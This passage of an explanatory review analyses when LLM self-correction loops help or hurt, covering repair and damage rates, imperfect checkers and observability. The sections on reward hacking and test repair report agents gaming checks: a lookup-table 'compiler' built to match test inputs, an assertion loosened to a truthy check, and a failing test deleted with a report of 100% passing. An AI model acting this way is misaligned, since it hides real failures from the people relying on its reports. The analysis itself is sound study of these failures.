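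Liu and Meng's most useful experiment changed the damage rate directly, using a "verify-first" prompt that has the model check its answer before revising it. The prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's damage rate from 2% to 0% and turned a 6.2-point loss into a 0.2-point gain, a difference far too large to be chance. It made almost no difference to models that were already below the boundary, as one would expect if it works by preventing damage. The small gain also shows how few errors GPT-4o-mini could repair. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can prevent losses, but that real gains need a higher repair rate, which probably has to come from training.

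A damage rate of 2% could explain a loss of 6.2 points only over several rounds, since a single round can't lower accuracy by more than 2 points. An earlier version of the paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, defines the rate per round, so losses can accumulate. A model that starts at 90% accuracy and repairs nothing would fall to 88.2%, 86.4%, 84.7% and 83.0% over four rounds. The loss would pass 6.2 points in the fourth round, or in the third if the 2% were rounded down from 2.4%. Any repairs would slow the decline.

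Liu and Meng also tried adaptive self-consistency, which stopped the harmful revisions. But it requires the model to state its confidence, and that step alone lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to fix a mistake because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition, the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the statement is presented as something the model has just written, and the model continues from there. If the model corrects the user's error but not its own, it must have had the knowledge to correct both.

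Tsui defines the blind spot as one minus the ratio of a model's success rate on its own errors to its success rate on a user's errors. If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's and in 28 when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. Across 14 open-weight models without special reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Two commercial models also had large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

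Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word carries no information about the mistake, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In common fine-tuning datasets, the median example contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait", "but" or "hmm". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

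Tsui also examined the internal activity of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The activity differed consistently between the two conditions, and shifting it in the direction of that difference made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" worked through a largely separate mechanism, so the speaker's role is only part of the explanation.

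These results give some support to having a second agent review work in a fresh context, where the draft no longer appears as the reviewer's own words. But the benefit may be small for mistakes that models make naturally. Most of the benchmark uses errors that someone else made or inserted. When Tsui took errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may well have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, no matter whose errors they appeared to be.

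The "Wait" result is also limited because every case in the benchmark contains an error. The experiment can therefore measure how often the word leads a model to fix a mistake, but not how often it leads a model to abandon a correct answer. It might do both, much as "Are you sure?" lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K.

### Tasks that are easy to check

A model may be poor at judging a long argument but good at checking an answer against explicit rules. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* on tasks that included SAT, a logic problem in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a formula is true. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula.

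All five models that Stav and colleagues tested improved on SAT. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and a Gemini Pro model rose from 97% to 100%. On other tasks the gains were smaller and less consistent. The researchers report repaired and broken answers as shares of all questions, which the table converts into repair and damage rates. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions.

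| Model and task | Before | After | Repair rate (α) | Damage rate (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |

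Claude Haiku 4.5 did more damage than its two small changes suggest. On HLE, it abandoned 77% of its correct answers and still gained accuracy, because it had few to lose. A model that starts at 11% on multiple-choice questions can gain by changing its answers almost at random, so this gain is poor evidence that it recognized its mistakes. On SAT, it fixed most of its errors without making any correct answers wrong, which is much more like real checking.

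Two language models rated each BBEH sub-task for how easily a solver could verify an answer and how much reasoning the sub-task required. The average gain from self-correction rose with both ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning (1 would mean identical rankings). Sub-tasks rated low on both, such as recommending films, showed little gain or a loss.

Results on word games were mixed. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues point out that such a high revision rate is a warning sign that can be measured without an answer key.

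*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, a broader comparison that covers 11 correction methods and seven datasets of common sense, mathematics and programming. Self-Refine raised average accuracy by 22.1 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 6.7 on MATH, by 5.3 on GSM8K and by only 1.1 on CommonsenseQA. Tie and colleagues conclude that complex reasoning benefits most from self-correction.

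The GPQA figure is suspect. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the models averaged 18.6% before correction and one scored only 7.5%. Something other than lack of knowledge, such as answers in the wrong format, must have lowered the first scores, and a second pass could fix that without any better reasoning. The GSM8K gain probably reflects a weak first prompt, the problem that Huang and colleagues described. Telling the models to reason step by step in their first answer raised accuracy by 5.5 points, slightly more than Self-Refine did. A weak first prompt can't explain the gain on MATH, however, because step-by-step prompting lowered the score there.

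The method also matters. Reflexion without outside tools lowered accuracy by 18.8 points on GSM8K and 16.1 on CommonsenseQA. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes specific questions to check its answer and then answers them, did much better. With this method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers on three of the harder datasets and changed 7.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If those rates held over repeated rounds, accuracy would level off at about 84%.

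### Training models to correct themselves

Training can change the repair and damage rates. The simplest approach is to fine-tune a model on examples of mistakes followed by corrections. Tsui found that 5,306 such examples reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. But when Yang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B only on examples with wrong first answers, it learned to reverse nearly every answer it was given.

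In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, researchers inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognize and correct them. Performance barely improved, even on simple tasks, and models that noticed an error often repeated it anyway. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Tsui's result, since Tsui measured the blind spot on errors the models had not made themselves. Models may learn to correct inserted errors without getting much better at correcting their own.

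Reinforcement learning can avoid this mismatch, because the model practices on its own answers and receives a reward when the result is correct. Kumar and colleagues used this approach in SCoRe (2024), which trains models to correct their own answers without outside help. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model both to verify its solutions and to correct them. It measures how often a wrong first attempt ends in a correct final answer and how often the reverse happens. Both measures cover all attempts within one response, so they aren't directly comparable with the repair and damage rates of a single round.

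*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) credits *S²R* with showing that reinforcement learning, rather than fine-tuning on examples, produces usable self-correction. It also cites ReVISE, a 2025 method that trains a model to verify its own work, as evidence that refinement can still become unstable and make outputs worse. Models trained to self-correct therefore still need to be tested for this damage.

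Today's reasoning models do much of their self-correction before they answer, in a long chain of reasoning where they often question a step, go back and try another route. When Tsui gave several of them an error in their own text, the most common first word of their continuation was a correction marker such as "Wait". A user who asks such a model to review its answer is adding a second round of checking.

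This should leave fewer easy mistakes for the outer loop. Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to its starting accuracy on most datasets. They count it as a reasoning model because it learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Stav and colleagues saw smaller gains for Gemini Pro than for weaker models on several tasks. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a single revision fixed 17% of DeepSeek's errors and 27% of GPT-3.5's, but DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

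### Results from late 2026

Corrections within a model's reasoning can be less effective than they look. *AhaPro* (2026) tests models on rebus puzzles, which represent a phrase through pictures, and compares the first answer a model explicitly favors in its reasoning with its final answer. In 172 comparisons for Gemini 3.5 Flash, leaving out one near-duplicate answer, the first answer was wrong 99 times, and the model corrected only three of these. The net gain was zero, so the model must also have changed three correct answers to wrong ones. Rebus puzzles may be unusually hard to correct by reasoning alone, because a model that misreads a picture gets no new evidence by thinking longer.

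Results are better in mathematics. *BiVerify* (2026) describes a system that checks solutions forward and backward over several rounds. It raised accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%, correcting 261 wrong answers and making 22 correct ones wrong. The first two checks produced 84.6% of the improvement.

Its records also allow a rough test of the two-rate rule's assumption that repaired answers are as likely to stay correct as original ones. The loop corrected 288 wrong answers at least once, but 27 of these (9%) were wrong again at the end. The published totals imply that about 540 answers were correct from the start, and the loop broke 22 of them (about 4%). Repaired answers therefore seem to have been more fragile, even though they had fewer rounds left to break in. If that holds elsewhere, a damage rate measured on first answers will be too low for later rounds.

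In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four current models on 170 competition problems, with up to three rounds of correction. Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 50.3%. Over all rounds, it corrected 17.3% of the wrong answers and made 4.5% of the correct ones wrong. Every model improved, from 4.1 points for Qwen3.6 to 12.4 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Accuracy rose even though the damage rate was well above Liu and Meng's 0.5% boundary, because the models started with so many errors.

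The low starting scores make it hard to generalize from this result. GPT-5.6 Luna began at 23.5%, although more than a third of the problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2025 averaged about 80% on those exams. The models probably ran with little or no extended reasoning, or ran out of space before giving an answer, which was counted as wrong. If so, Self-Refine may have supplied reasoning that a normal first attempt would have included.

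Zou and colleagues also compared self-correction with a majority vote over three attempts, which scored only 39.6%. But they ran all methods at temperature 0, where repeated attempts tend to be nearly identical, so voting adds little. The comparison therefore doesn't overturn the earlier finding that voting does better with the same amount of compute.

Zou and colleagues propose a more careful way of checking, which produced a much larger gain on the same first answers. Their method breaks a solution into a sequence of claims and checks them in order, using mathematical software where a claim needs exact calculation. It stops at the first claim that fails and has the model rework the solution from there. It corrected 152 wrong answers and made 5 correct ones wrong, compared with about 68 and 13 for Self-Refine, and accuracy reached 63.8%. On DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, it used about two and a half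 times as many tokens. The software supplies outside information, so the gain can't count as purely intrinsic self-correction.

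## Noisy and biased checkers

As with Boyd's heated plate, a thermometer that reads too high leaves a room too cold, and a stronger controller doesn't help. Engineers call a systematic difference between a sensor's reading and the true value sensor bias. A feedback loop reduces the error it measures, so a stronger controller brings the reading closer to the set point and carries more of the bias into the room's temperature. If the thermometer reads two degrees high, a controller that responds in proportion to the measured error makes the room 1.82 degrees colder than it would be with an accurate thermometer at a gain of 10, and 1.98 degrees colder at a gain of 100. A controller that keeps adjusting until the reading matches the set point leaves the room two degrees too cold.

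The same thing happens when an agent has to write 500 words and its word counter skips headings. If the headings contain 40 words, the agent stops at 540 words, when the counter shows 500. Most checkers in self-correction loops pass or reject an output instead of returning a number, and they can be wrong in two ways.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe a checker by two error rates. (They are a different group from the makers of CyberCorrect.) The false acceptance rate, ρ0, is the probability that the checker passes a wrong output. The false rejection rate, ρ1, is the probability that it rejects a correct one. Together they give the checker's discrimination:

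J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1

J is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that tosses a coin or accepts everything has a J of 0.

A checker with ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.1 accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.7. Most of the checkers Wu and colleagues measured were much worse. When the small model Qwen2.5-3B judged its own GSM8K answers, it accepted 44% of the wrong ones and rejected 17% of the correct ones, for a J of 0.39. Llama-3-8B accepted 36% of its wrong answers and only 39% of its correct ones. Its J was 0.03, so its verdicts barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

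### How a checker changes the ceiling

Suppose a loop checks every output in every round and revises only the ones that the checker rejects. A wrong output becomes correct only if the checker rejects it and the revision then works, so the effective repair rate is (1 − ρ0)α. A correct output breaks only if the checker wrongly rejects it and the revision then does damage, so the effective damage rate is ρ1β. Putting these into the formula for the accuracy ceiling gives:

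ceiling = (1 − ρ0)α / ((1 − ρ0)α + ρ1β)

If α and β are both 0.2 and the loop revises everything, the ceiling is 50%. With a checker whose error rates are ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.1, the effective repair rate is 0.16, the effective damage rate is 0.02, and the ceiling rises to about 89%.

Without a checker, the ratio of correct to wrong outputs settles at α/β. The checker multiplies this ratio by (1 − ρ0)/ρ1, which is 8 in the example. This multiplier is above 1 exactly when J is positive, so any checker that does better than chance raises the ceiling. If J is 0, the loop revises fewer outputs and approaches the same ceiling more slowly.

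Two checkers with the same J can lead to different ceilings. A checker that accepts half of the wrong outputs but never rejects a correct one has a J of 0.5 and a ceiling of 100%, because repeated checks eventually catch every mistake. A checker that rejects every wrong output and half of the correct ones also has a J of 0.5, but its ceiling is 67% when the repair and damage rates are equal.

The table applies the formula to rates that Wu and colleagues measured. For the rows marked "altered", they changed a number or condition in the reviser's copy of the problem to provoke damage.

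| Model and task | J | Start | Ceiling if the loop revises everything | Ceiling if it revises only rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 0.39 | 74.0% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K, altered | 0.46 | 70.0% | 29% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K, altered | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 0.77 | 79.8% | 3% | 20% |

The checker in the last row is a process reward model, trained to grade individual steps of a solution. It improves the odds more than sevenfold. But the reviser fixed only 2% of wrong answers and broke 62% of correct ones, so the ceiling stays far below the starting accuracy. Wu and colleagues also conclude that a good checker can't remove the risk of a bad reviser, noting that accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 15.0% after five rounds. In that test, however, the loop revised every answer regardless of the verdict, so we can't tell from the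 result how much using the verdicts would have helped.

### When the checker repeats its mistakes

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, so a wrong output that passes one round may be caught in the next. But a test suite normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same program, so a wrong program that passes once will keep passing.

In the example with α = β = 0.2, a wrong output then has a 20% chance in each round of being permanently accepted and a 16% chance of becoming correct. If half of the outputs are correct at the start and each revised version gets a fresh verdict, accuracy ends at about 71%, well below 89%. A loop that stops at the first acceptance reaches the same accuracy even if its checker is random, because it never rechecks an accepted output.

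The initial accuracy also matters in such a loop. From 90%, accuracy rises to about 93%, because the checker accepts most correct answers straight away and the loop then doesn't change them.

A checker can also repeat the same mistake from one version to the next. A test suite without a leap-year case will pass every version of a date function that has the leap-year bug. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers only on 20 of 100 tasks, and on those it accepts every wrong answer. The loop never repairs those 20 tasks, while accuracy on the other 80 approaches 91%, so the overall ceiling is about 73%.

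Asking the checker several times helps only if its mistakes differ from one vote to the next. With a false acceptance rate of 20%, a majority of eight independent votes would accept only 1% of wrong outputs. Wu and colleagues polled their checker eight times per round. In the altered test with Qwen2.5-3B, single votes accepted 36% of wrong answers, so a majority of eight independent votes would have accepted about 12%. The actual majority accepted 24% of the answers that a revision had just broken. The checker probably repeated some mistakes across votes, although newly broken answers may also be more convincing than the average wrong answer.

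Using different models as judges doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) combined judges from three model families, and the group still accepted 55% of the errors.

### Acceptance and true quality

The share of outputs that a checker accepts depends on accuracy in a simple way:

acceptance = ρ0 + J × accuracy

The example checker's acceptance rate is 55% when accuracy is 50%, and 76% when accuracy is 80%. As long as the error rates are fixed and J is positive, average acceptance and accuracy move in the same direction. Wu and colleagues argue that acceptance can rise while accuracy falls if J is low or the error rates drift, but a low J alone only makes the movement hard to see. At a J of 0.03, a 10-point fall in accuracy lowers acceptance by 0.3 points, which random variation would easily hide.

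Average accuracy and average acceptance can move in opposite directions only if at least one of the checker's error rates changes. For example, suppose the checker always accepts 90% of correct answers. If accuracy falls from 60% to 50% while false acceptance rises from 20% to 60%, overall acceptance rises from 62% to 75%.

Such drift can happen even if the checker always gives the same output the same verdict. A loop leaves accepted outputs alone and keeps rewriting the rest, so the remaining wrong outputs are increasingly ones the checker accepts. If the example checker has fixed verdicts, the damage rate is 20% and the repair rate is only 2%, accuracy falls from 95% to 93.4% while acceptance rises from 86.5% to 100%.

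Wu and colleagues report their largest decline in an experiment where accuracy rose from 45% to 87% in two rounds and then fell to 12% by the sixth. They had cut the first drafts short at 256 tokens, which explains much of the rise, and they began altering the reviser's copy of the problem in round three, which explains the fall. The experiment therefore shows how corrupted input affects a loop, but not that loops decay like this on their own.

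### Revisions that exploit the checker

The revisions themselves can also cause drift if they respond to the checker's weaknesses. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. It was first known as a problem of training, but Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that it can also develop within one conversation, without any training.

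In one experiment, GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times in each of four set-ups and also scored the essays. Its scores rose and stayed high. Human readers using the same rubric gave much lower scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept improving.

A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the shared history, not just from using a model as judge. When author and judge saw different amounts of that history, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This evidence for reviewing work in a fresh context is stronger than the support in Anthropic's guide, which gives the same advice. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

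Pan, Jones and colleagues, in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, used the term for a different effect. Their agent repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, which also made them more toxic. An accurate engagement score could still leave out something that matters, such as toxicity.

Later studies used coding tasks, where researchers can hold back some of the tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found that in 73.8% of runs on KernelBench, which involves speeding up programs for graphics chips, agents improved their visible scores without improving on the hidden tasks. The same happened in 46.8% of runs on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithmic optimization problems. The overall share of such runs grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some growth is expected because a run can count only after its visible score has improved,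 and more steps give it more chances to improve.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set 30 larger tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests covered features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and further search didn't reliably close the gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

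Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. An agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap, so the measure mixes exploitation with ordinary bugs. Weaker models had larger gaps, which a lack of skill explains at least as well as cheating does. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. A small gap on a benchmark is therefore limited reassurance.

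*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a clearer case of revisions that suit the judge without improving the work. A program was rewriting an agent's prompt to raise the score that a language model gave to the agent's explanations. The model gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain keywords, so the new prompt made every explanation open with a stock passage full of them. The scores went up although the passage added nothing.

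The same team had tuned its judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement was 51.9%. A checker's error rate can therefore be far too low when measured on the examples used to tune it, even before an agent's revisions exploit the checker.

Training against a judge can further widen the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy. In Zhou's experiment, training a model on its own verdicts raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. If both final figures describe the same answers, correct answers account for at most 20 of the 94 points, so the judge accepted at least 92% of the wrong ones.

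This drift isn't inevitable. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites its own agents, using one signal inside each agent's run and a separate one to choose between agents. Reward hacking declined over successive versions on a set of tasks outside the selection benchmark. Separating the signals may explain this, but the experiment doesn't identify which rewrites caused the decline.

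### Repairs that weaken the test

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* distinguishes exploiting a gap in a test, which leaves the test unchanged, from tampering with the measurement itself, such as by editing the test. It uses "wireheading" only for tampering.

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) gives two examples from an agent whose job was to repair failing tests. One test required a value to equal 5. On the fourth attempt, the agent changed it to require only a "truthy" value, which almost any number other than zero satisfies. In another suite, after several failed repairs, the agent deleted the failing test and reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed.

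Li, Yu and Yuan (2026) measured this kind of weakening in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*. The task was to complete tests for Java programs by writing the missing assertion, the line that states the expected result. The study treated the existing program as correct, so a good assertion had to pass on it and fail on faulty versions.

ChatAssert is a system that runs each assertion and, if it fails, asks the model to fix it. In one example, the first assertion required a pool to contain exactly one connection, but it used the wrong name for the pool. The second version required more than zero connections. The third, which passed, required only that the object managing the pool exist. Correcting the name would have kept the original check.

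With Qwen3-Coder-30B, ChatAssert's assertions passed in 68.4% of cases, compared with 55.0% for a single direct request. Li and colleagues then made small changes to the programs and counted how many the tests caught. On the 152 problems where every method had produced a passing test, tests from the direct request caught 92.8% of the changes and ChatAssert's caught 87.5%. Tests with an assertion that always passes caught 39.8%, because running a test can expose a fault before the assertion runs. ChatAssert's assertions therefore added about a tenth less to that baseline than the direct request's did. The difference was similar with GPT-5-mini.

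That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repair. The direct request had already succeeded on these problems, so ChatAssert may not have needed to repair many of them, and its prompts differ in other ways. Li and colleagues also found that assertions that first passed in later rounds caught fewer faults, but the problems that reach later rounds are probably harder. The example shows that weakening happens, and the figures are consistent with it but don't show how much of the loss it causes.

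Repair also produced more working tests, which more than made up for the weaker assertions. Across all problems, counting a failed test as catching nothing, ChatAssert's tests caught 59.0% of the faults, compared with 50.8% for tests from the direct request. Li and colleagues raised the figure to 73.2% by giving the model more relevant information about the program and dropping the repair loop.

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, found a fault in the checker rather than in the assertions. They generated test inputs for programming contests and took the expected outputs from one accepted solution. After they mutated the inputs, the tests appeared to catch 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points more of the faulty programs. But many of the mutated inputs broke the rules of the problem, so the accepted solution's outputs for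 them were not valid expected answers.

Liang and colleagues then removed every test on which other accepted solutions failed or disagreed. The gain shrank to between −1.5 and 2.2 points. Two reviewers judged 94% of the rejected inputs to be invalid, which supports the explanation. Adding one more accepted solution removed most of the false gain, presumably because independently written programs behave differently on invalid input.

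They also tested whether models use the feedback they get in a three-round loop. One version showed the model which faulty programs each of its tests had caught. A placebo version used the same format but shuffled the results. Compared with independent attempts, real feedback lowered Qwen2.5's score by 6.1 points and raised Qwen3.5's by 2.7. The placebo lowered Qwen2.5's score by 6.2 points and raised Qwen3.5's by 3.2. Most of the effect therefore came from the form of the exchange, or from the general sense of progress that the placebo preserved, rather than from the specific results. A follow-up on other problems was inconclusive, so detailed feedback may still have a small benefit.

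### False alarms about correct code

AI agents that correct their own code often test it against a simple reference program, which is slow but easier to write correctly. If the reference is wrong, it raises false alarms about correct code. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted these alarms on 182 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest tasks.

ExeCRE has a model write ten reference programs and runs them on hundreds of random inputs. It estimates each program's reliability from the pattern of agreement, using a statistical method developed for combining labels from people of unknown reliability. It uses the best program only if its score reaches 0.95. Otherwise, the loop relies on the few tests published with the problem.

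| Method, with GPT-5.2 | Problems with false alarms | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | – | 62.7% |
| ConTested | 104.6 | 55.6% |
| TextGrad | 113.2 | 69.9% |
| ExeCRE | 14.0 | 72.8% |

TextGrad, in which a language model criticizes the code, raised false alarms on 113 problems, when GPT-5.2 had solved only about 114 at the first attempt. Accuracy still rose by 7 points, so the revisions must have left most of the correct programs working. ConTested, which repairs its tests along with the code, raised slightly fewer false alarms but ended with lower accuracy than the single attempt. These results are consistent with the effective damage rate, ρ1β, in which a false alarm lowers accuracy only if the revision that follows breaks working code.

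ExeCRE removed almost 90% of TextGrad's false alarms but scored only 2.9 points higher. Much of its benefit probably comes from avoiding needless work.

Reference programs written by the same model may share a mistake, which would make their agreement misleading. Dong and colleagues looked at cases where all the wrong programs behaved identically. ExeCRE adopted a wrong reference in 10.2% of these, about as often as when the wrong programs behaved in five or more different ways. But on average fewer than two of the ten programs were wrong in these cases, so the correct ones easily outnumbered them. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when most of the programs share one mistake.

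Feedback from poor tests can be worse than no feedback. *ExecCritic* (2026) gave one repair agent tests from different sources on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The agent resolved 68.3% of the issues without feedback, 72.6% with tests from a model trained to write them, and 77.6% with tests known to be correct. With tests from the same model before training, the rate was 8.0 points lower than after training, which works out to 64.6%, below the rate without feedback.

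Harmful rounds seem to be rare when the checker is a project's own tests. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a coding agent had up to four rounds to fix each of 55 real issues and stopped once the tests passed. At most 2.9% of rounds made things worse. But the same tests guided the loop and scored the result, so the study couldn't detect a wrong fix that passed them.

### Wrong repair instructions

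A checker may correctly detect an error but misidentify its cause. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, tested how five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, respond to such a misdiagnosis. They gave the models 538 faulty Python programs, each with a correct instruction, a plausible instruction that blamed the wrong part of the code, or no instruction.

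All five models performed worst, or close to worst, when given the wrong instruction, and the three open-weight models did worse with it than with no instruction. Yet when asked separately whether the instruction identified the real cause, the models mostly answered that it didn't, so recognizing a bad diagnosis was not enough to stop them from acting on it. GPT-5.3 Codex resisted the wrong instruction best.

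Jaiswal and colleagues then continued for five rounds with the programs that the wrong instruction had made worse. In each round, the prompt included a new wrong instruction from another model and a failing test. The models mostly kept following the wrong instructions, even though the test gave them accurate information. When the wrong instructions stopped and the models had five more rounds to repair the code on their own, most of the programs never passed more tests than the original faulty version.

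These later stages overstate how often damage would become permanent in ordinary use, because they include only programs that had already got worse. The models also ran with little or no extended reasoning. Jaiswal and colleagues tried higher reasoning settings on a sample of 100 problems and found no improvement, but several models used up their token limit before writing any code. The lack of improvement therefore reflects the limit at least as much as the models' ability to recover.

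## Errors the feedback does not reveal

Everything a checker reports can be accurate and it can still miss an error, because it measures only part of what matters. An accurate thermometer in the living room won't detect a frozen pipe in the attic. Control engineers study this problem as observability, a concept Rudolf Kálmán introduced in 1960. A system is observable if someone who knows how it behaves can work out its full internal state from the sensor readings over time.

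### The rank test

Consider a train moving at constant speed along a straight track. Its state consists of two numbers, position and velocity, and a sensor takes a reading every second. From one reading to the next, the state changes as follows:

next position = position + velocity

next velocity = velocity

The coefficients form a matrix A with the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). A second matrix, C, describes the sensor and is the row (1, 0) if the sensor reads position or (0, 1) if it reads velocity. The first reading depends on the starting state through C, and the second through the product CA. Stacking these two rows gives the observability matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has full rank, which for a 2×2 matrix means its determinant is not zero.

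| Sensor reads | First row (C) | Second row (CA) | Determinant | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| Velocity | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | No |

If a train's position readings, taken one second apart, are 300 and 320 meters, its velocity must be 20 meters per second. But if the only instrument is a speedometer that reads 20 every time, the train could be anywhere on the line. Hogg (2025) gives the same warning about measuring only velocities in *Advanced Control Systems*. Waiting longer doesn't help, because each further reading adds another row (0, 1) to the observability matrix. Braking or accelerating doesn't help either. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call a state unobservable if it produces the same readings as the zero state under every possible input.

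### Two faults, one of them tested

In the earlier example of a function that counts the days between two dates, the model fixed a leap-year fault and stopped when all ten tests passed. Suppose the function also returns a negative number if the later date comes first. If every test puts the earlier date first, the loop stops without fixing this second fault.

The state is two numbers that record whether each fault is present. Faults don't change by themselves, so A leaves both numbers as they are. The tests detect only the first fault, so C and CA are both (1, 0), and the matrix with those rows has determinant 0. Real programs aren't linear systems, so this matrix is only an illustration. But it is also true of real programs that if two of them give the same results on every available test, a loop that receives only those results can't distinguish them. A coding agent has an advantage over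 a thermostat because it may notice the second fault while reading the code.

This differs from sensor bias, where the report itself is wrong. All ten test results were accurate, but the tests covered only some of the function's behavior. The false acceptance rate, ρ0, doesn't distinguish the two problems, because a wrong program passes in both cases. A biased checker needs correcting, whereas an incomplete one needs another test, such as one with the dates reversed.

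Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, measured the problem by splitting the tests for 31 secure-coding tasks into a visible set and a hidden set that covers different behaviors. One function for validating web addresses passed every visible test but failed hidden ones with deeply nested subdomains and encoded characters. In one set of 55 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first programs all passed the visible tests, so the repair loop never started. Ten of them failed the hidden tests. (The paper's text says five, but its results table gives a success rate of 81.8%, or 45 of 55.)

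In their data, a pass after repair also appears to be weaker evidence of correctness than a pass at the first attempt. When the models saw only the task description, 213 of 465 programs passed the visible tests, and 12 of these (6%) failed the hidden ones. After receiving the test logs, the models got another 147 programs to pass all the visible tests, and 37 of these (25%) failed the hidden ones. The repairs themselves may not be the cause of the higher failure rate, because programs that need repair probably come more often from hard tasks and weak models.

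### How often passing patches are wrong

Similar gaps appear in full-sized software projects. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, from the benchmark's 30 best agents at the end of 2025. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the software had to send a password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail if the password was stored as a number.

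A test suite can run every line of a program and still miss many faults. Yu and colleagues distinguish code that no test runs from code that a test runs without checking the relevant result. Their first set of new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for code that had not yet run raised this number only to 198, while adding tests aimed at plausible but wrong patches raised it to 251.

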